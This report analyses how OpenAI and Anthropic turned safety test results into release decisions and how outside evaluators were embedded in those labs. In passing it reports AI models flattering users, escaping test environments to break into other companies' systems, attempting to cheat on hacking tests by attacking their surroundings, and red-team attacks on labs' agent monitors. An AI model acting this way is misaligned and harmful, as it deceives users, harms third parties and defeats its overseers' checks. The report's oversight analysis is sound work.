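In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks because Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same kind of audit.

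Risk-reducing research should look like this at an early stage. The failures became less common in tests that the agents could not easily game, and Chen and colleagues published their code so that other developers can use the methods. They don't report that Anthropic changed a product because of the study, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy further training. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on its own for days.

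AI agents may not do the rest of safety research equally well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of this research involves vague questions whose answers people cannot reliably judge. Even agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could then make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it describes a worse problem than public relations, because the managers deciding whether to release a model would be falsely reassured along with the public.

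## What happened when safety findings met release decisions at AI labs

Many labs have published rules for what to do when tests suggest a model is dangerous, and several cases since 2025 show how labs have handled inconvenient findings.

### How a safety framework turns a test into a decision

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking test results on its models to required safeguards or pauses. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

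The company starts with a possible harm, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, and works out which of a model's abilities would make that harm much more likely. It sets a threshold for that ability and decides what safeguards a model above the threshold would need. Then it tests each new model. If a model is over the threshold and the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to delay the release.

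Critical is OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

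An AI lab that sets a safety threshold in advance commits itself before it sees the result, much as a drug company does when it registers a trial. But unlike a drug company, which cannot approve its own drug, the lab runs the tests, interprets them and can rewrite the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment, but only if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway.

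A lot depends on how the company treats an inconclusive test. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only when the danger is more likely than not would release the model without them. One that adds them unless the chance is below 5% would not. If the safeguards cost 10 units and prevent 100 units of harm when the model really is over the threshold, they are worth having whenever the chance exceeds

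10 ÷ 100 = 10%.

If the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, its own break-even point is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, so the laxer rule is better for it financially. Expensive safeguards also give a company a reason not to conclude that its model needs them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has made this argument about its own earlier policy.

The table covers five decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

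| Case | What testing had found | Who knew before the decision | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off | OpenAI staff | Launch | Withdrawal within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Anthropic staff | Launch with stronger safeguards | Extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests |
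| Anthropic's framework, February 2026 | Tests were too ambiguous to show whether models had passed some thresholds | Anthropic, which had published some of its doubts | Drop the commitment to pause | Some outsiders' trust |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Outside testers got round the safeguards | OpenAI and a UK government institute | Change the safeguards and launch | Not disclosed |
| Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | OpenAI staff | Pause some training and delay the release | Weeks of delay and continuing monitoring costs |

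### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, began withdrawing the update the following Monday, and published an explanation that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

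Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talk to each model before release said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The company launched because of the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

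The user trial was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable, and its user trials rely partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to seek approval would therefore tend to do well in the trial.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not made their work part of the release process. Any findings on emotional reliance therefore had no set route to the people deciding on the update. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users.

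Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when user data look good. The public failure may have changed its releases more than the earlier research did. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because they don't see the updates it blocks.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its framework called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. All its earlier models had launched at level 2. Level 3 covers models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3, but it could not rule this out, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported.

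The main addition was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also had more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how quickly data can leave the company's secure computers. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

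Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and acknowledged that the classifiers might block some legitimate questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since added similar classifiers. The case is good evidence of risk-reducing research, because an uncertain test result led Anthropic to change its product at some expense. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been unready or very expensive. The company had expected since its previous model that it might soon need them, so it had time to prepare.

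On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also made level 3 easier to meet by revising a footnote on which thieves the security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* shows that some outsiders were already suspicious. Anthropic deserves less credit for meeting a standard it had just lowered, although the change did not affect the weapons classifiers.

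### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's framework originally implied that the company would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic explained that its test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. One company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels, and governments had been slow to act. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

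Critics have a better argument in Anthropic's treatment of one threshold than in the general change, because a threshold does little to bind a company that can raise it as its models approach it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so outsiders still got some of the analysis.

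Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but grew more positive. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

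They also note that many people believed the old commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them, so the company probably gained some legitimacy from a promise it never had to keep. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for risky behaviour, said Anthropic believed it had to shift into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up.

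Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match. Both conditions depend on what other companies do. An April update clarified that Anthropic can also pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made different release decisions about models with similar hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to its model, Mythos, only to US organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

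Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute's experts found a way around those safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that further outside testing confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The finding apparently led to a change, but OpenAI, which wanted to launch, also decided that the change was good enough.

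Anthropic's caution also drew suspicion. When asked about Mythos, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI. He compared it to telling people you are about to bomb them and then offering to sell them a shelter.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Four months later, OpenAI faced a similar accusation. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

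On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The company also took on the continuing expense of a new monitoring system, which checks a model's internal activity as it writes and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The safeguards on the released model can also interrupt customers' legitimate work.

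By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. One set of tests gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests when it had no production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September, when *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that it was harder to monitor for bad behaviour.

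The finding about Astra changed a product's safeguards and release date, so it meets the decision-change criterion. The pause in training cannot be credited to safety research alone, because it also followed a real break-in.

Outsiders had little way of checking OpenAI's reasons for the pause. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that people online suspected the pause was marketing or wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Liu also reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth and that its quarterly operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Those pressures make a pause purely for marketing less likely, because delay is expensive, but they would also give OpenAI more reason to make excuses for a failed run. Astra's strong results are some evidence against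 the theory that the run had failed.

Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a training pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, since Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during testing. OpenAI's new safeguards were not sufficient either, and in late September it disclosed another escape and paused training again.

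### Safeguards that labs had but did not use

On 29 September 2026, GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told reporters that labs often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. Chan said this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name one, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. He added that labs' published safety tests may not reflect how they have used the models. A day earlier, Chan and Manning had published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. That paper is about a future risk, so its other authors did not necessarily endorse these remarks.

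Both companies have acknowledged part of the problem. Anthropic said that when its models hacked the three companies, they lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced them "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

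Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack anything. But they can measure its ability while still monitoring it and keeping it away from the internet. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not used in the experiment, would have prevented the break-in. More monitoring alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's report on the incident showed that its existing monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

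Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Under its February policy, Anthropic's public risk reports cover internal models only if the company decides those models pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

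Chan and Manning did not say how often labs leave safeguards off. The known cases involve models that broke into other organisations' systems, and such break-ins are hard to conceal. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026), Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It involved a model still in development and happened because a testing contractor set up the test incorrectly.

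### What departing staff said

In February 2026, some of the researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week of each other (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted much more attention. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reported that he was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating AI's capabilities.

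These general charges of recklessness include no example of managers overruling a test result, so they are weaker evidence about how labs treat findings than the former Meta researchers' accounts of specific studies.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues is more informative. Important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

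Anthropic's researchers seem much freer to voice alarm than Meta's were, and its policy rules out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns. But that freedom does not give them control over what the company builds. Anthropic kept developing more powerful models although the head of its alignment research had said publicly that it lacked a plan. If Anthropic's argument about competitors is right, stopping alone would achieve little, so such warnings would reduce risk mainly by persuading governments and other labs to act too. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that, in the days after Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

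### Which findings outsiders hear about

All these cases were unusual enough to attract attention. When a tester finds a fault and an engineer fixes it within days, journalists are unlikely to report it, and the company may not mention it either. People who resign in protest are also likely to be among the most worried.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its framework reported lapses that few people outside the field would hear of. The company had finished one set of tests three days late, and some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and changed its procedures.

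A lab can look much better or worse than it is, depending on what becomes public. The figures below are invented. Each lab has 100 unwelcome findings in a year.

| | Careful lab whose staff often leak | Careless lab with a busy press office |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that lead to a fix | 90 | 50 |
| Findings that managers ignore | 10 | 50 |
| Fixes that outsiders hear about | 3 | 10 |
| Ignored findings that outsiders hear about | 5 | 2 |
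| Share ignored, judging by what outsiders hear | 63% | 17% |
| True share ignored | 10% | 50% |

An outsider would wrongly conclude that the first lab was the careless one. The five cases from two real companies show that each has sometimes acted on worrying safety findings, and that OpenAI once launched despite its testers' doubts. They don't show how often either company acts on such findings.

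Some of the missing information probably exists. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, staff can anonymously report possible breaches, and the board receives a quarterly summary that includes reports the company could not substantiate. The policy allows but does not require Anthropic to tell the public about a serious breach.

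## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI lab's managers and staff know how it handled a worrying test result, but everyone else usually has to rely on the company's account. Outside evaluators can check that account. OpenAI has let some of them test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to take on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to non-public models or documents. Their contracts determine what they can see and publish, and therefore how much the public learns beyond what the company would have revealed itself.

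### How earlier reviews worked

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking tasks. They wanted to see whether someone with bad intentions could push it over the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. In October 2025 the non-profit METR published a review of their methods.

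OpenAI asked METR only for advice on extra tests and better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, limited to suggestions its staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI had partly addressed.

The review improved the testing. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that seemed especially important because the earlier model o3 had already beaten experts on OpenAI's other three. The original version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version, which made them look less dangerous.

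The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was to explain how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI described "a holistic process" and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the results against those thresholds, as they could with a drug trial's registered plan.

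METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference from its discussion of the thresholds. The reference was to differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR disclosed the edit and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge how much it mattered.

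METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had gone through a similar process. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato considered the review reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as formal oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and published non-public information only if the company approved it.

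Anthropic's older terms were also strict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because evaluators who expect an objection may leave something out. There is no sign that METR did so, but readers could not tell if it had.

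### The September pledges

Evaluators had also complained that they saw models too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo argued that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like those behind July's break-in at Hugging Face.

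In September 2026, after that incident, both companies promised evaluators much more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and both companies later signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators.

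On 22 September, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that labs would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and that labs could request redactions. OpenAI also wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each claim in a safety case should name the risks it covers and be specific enough to test against evidence, which would make it much more useful to an outsider than a general promise to be responsible.

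### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

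Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications. It kept a contractual right to redact METR's reports before publication, but only for narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free model use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its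 own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's pilots

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, each covering its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
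- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task.

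Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's pilot could still reduce risk more than the other three by the decision-change criterion, because its findings will go directly to the people who can fix the training. The public will probably learn less from it about whether OpenAI is careful.

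The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and related records |
| Talks with employees | Staff encouraged to share information | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is told | Not covered in the published terms |
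| What the company can ask to redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee's description of a fault isn't enough to get the fault into the report.

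Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. This right eases the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, because an evaluator can tell outsiders that OpenAI removed important evidence, even if the outsiders can't see it.

### Transluce's terms as an example

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

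Suppose Transluce suspects that one of OpenAI's tests misses most cases of a model deceiving its users. It may need more records to confirm this. OpenAI decides whether to provide them, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

If Transluce confirms the fault using a model that OpenAI has released, it can publish the finding. OpenAI sees the report first and might ask Transluce to remove something, such as the design of the test. Transluce would then have less evidence to present, but could tell readers if the removal meaningfully affected its conclusions.

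The agreement gives Transluce access to at least one internal model but lets it publish findings only about released ones, so it can't publish the result if it finds the fault only in an internal model. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press managers to fix the test. The finding could therefore reduce risk without becoming public, but outsiders would not know whether anyone had acted on it.

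Transluce can't publish results on internal models. This is the most important restriction in the agreement, because Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to arise in those models. Since readers know about the restriction in advance, they can't take Transluce's silence as good news or as a sign that OpenAI is hiding something.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governing structure, and the published terms provide no appeal outside that structure.

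### The AEF-1 standard

Terms like these are hard to compare when every evaluator describes them differently. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the pilot's conditions in its final report.

If outside evaluators describe their conditions against the same standard, readers should be able to tell a weak finding from a weak assessment more easily, without having to compare contracts. An evaluator who reports no serious problems after six months with full records has found out more than one who reports the same after a week with a few selected documents.

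AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators and does not oblige companies to let them in. Transluce has promised to document the conditions of its evaluations, but not that they will meet every requirement. The standard would put more pressure on the labs if evaluators refused work that fell below it, or if customers and regulators disregarded assessments that fell short. Until then, its main use will be to make restrictions on evaluators visible.

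### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots."

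Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they would study, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilots. But he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

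The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. But the pilots may still be useful, because six people with a well-chosen question and the right records could find more than a larger team that has to look at everything. A company also has sensible reasons to start small when access could expose its secrets. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the restrictions are temporary.

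### The dismissal of three safety researchers

After the pledge and before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

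Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They also gave some account of each case.

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies during an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still developing its rules for it. He said separately that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.
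- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

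OpenAI answered the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

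Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. The researchers' account is much more specific, but it is only one side's, and OpenAI may know things it can't discuss. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to help an investigation. This is more likely when the company is still writing the rules, as the letter acknowledges it is.

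Whoever is right, an employee who has seen METR's main contact lose his job may hesitate before telling an evaluator about a fault, especially if the limits are unclear. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The pilots' lists of approved employees give staff a clearer but narrow rule.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the pilots. The access is narrower than Altman promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this, and one of the limits, OpenAI's plan to request redactions, predates the dismissals.

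### What evaluators have published

Evaluators have revealed some things that the labs would probably have preferred to keep quiet. According to METR's list of publications, *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, found several new weaknesses, and published an account in March 2026. An October report described a similar exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

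In May, METR (2026) criticised the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. This is evidence that an outside review can change what a company publishes, though a better-argued report does not by itself make a model safer.

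METR published its most revealing work on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

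The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The last column shows how many months of progress at the old rate would equal one year of progress at the new rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | 24 (16 to 36) |
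| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

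Anthropic had been less direct in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

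The difference matters because Anthropic set its new threshold in February at a pace of two years of progress in one year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private report could hardly have challenged the company on this point.

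### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one.

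Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on an uncertain question. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories, so the November redactions don't show how those terms will work. The narrow categories may still turn out to cover information that could help competitors.

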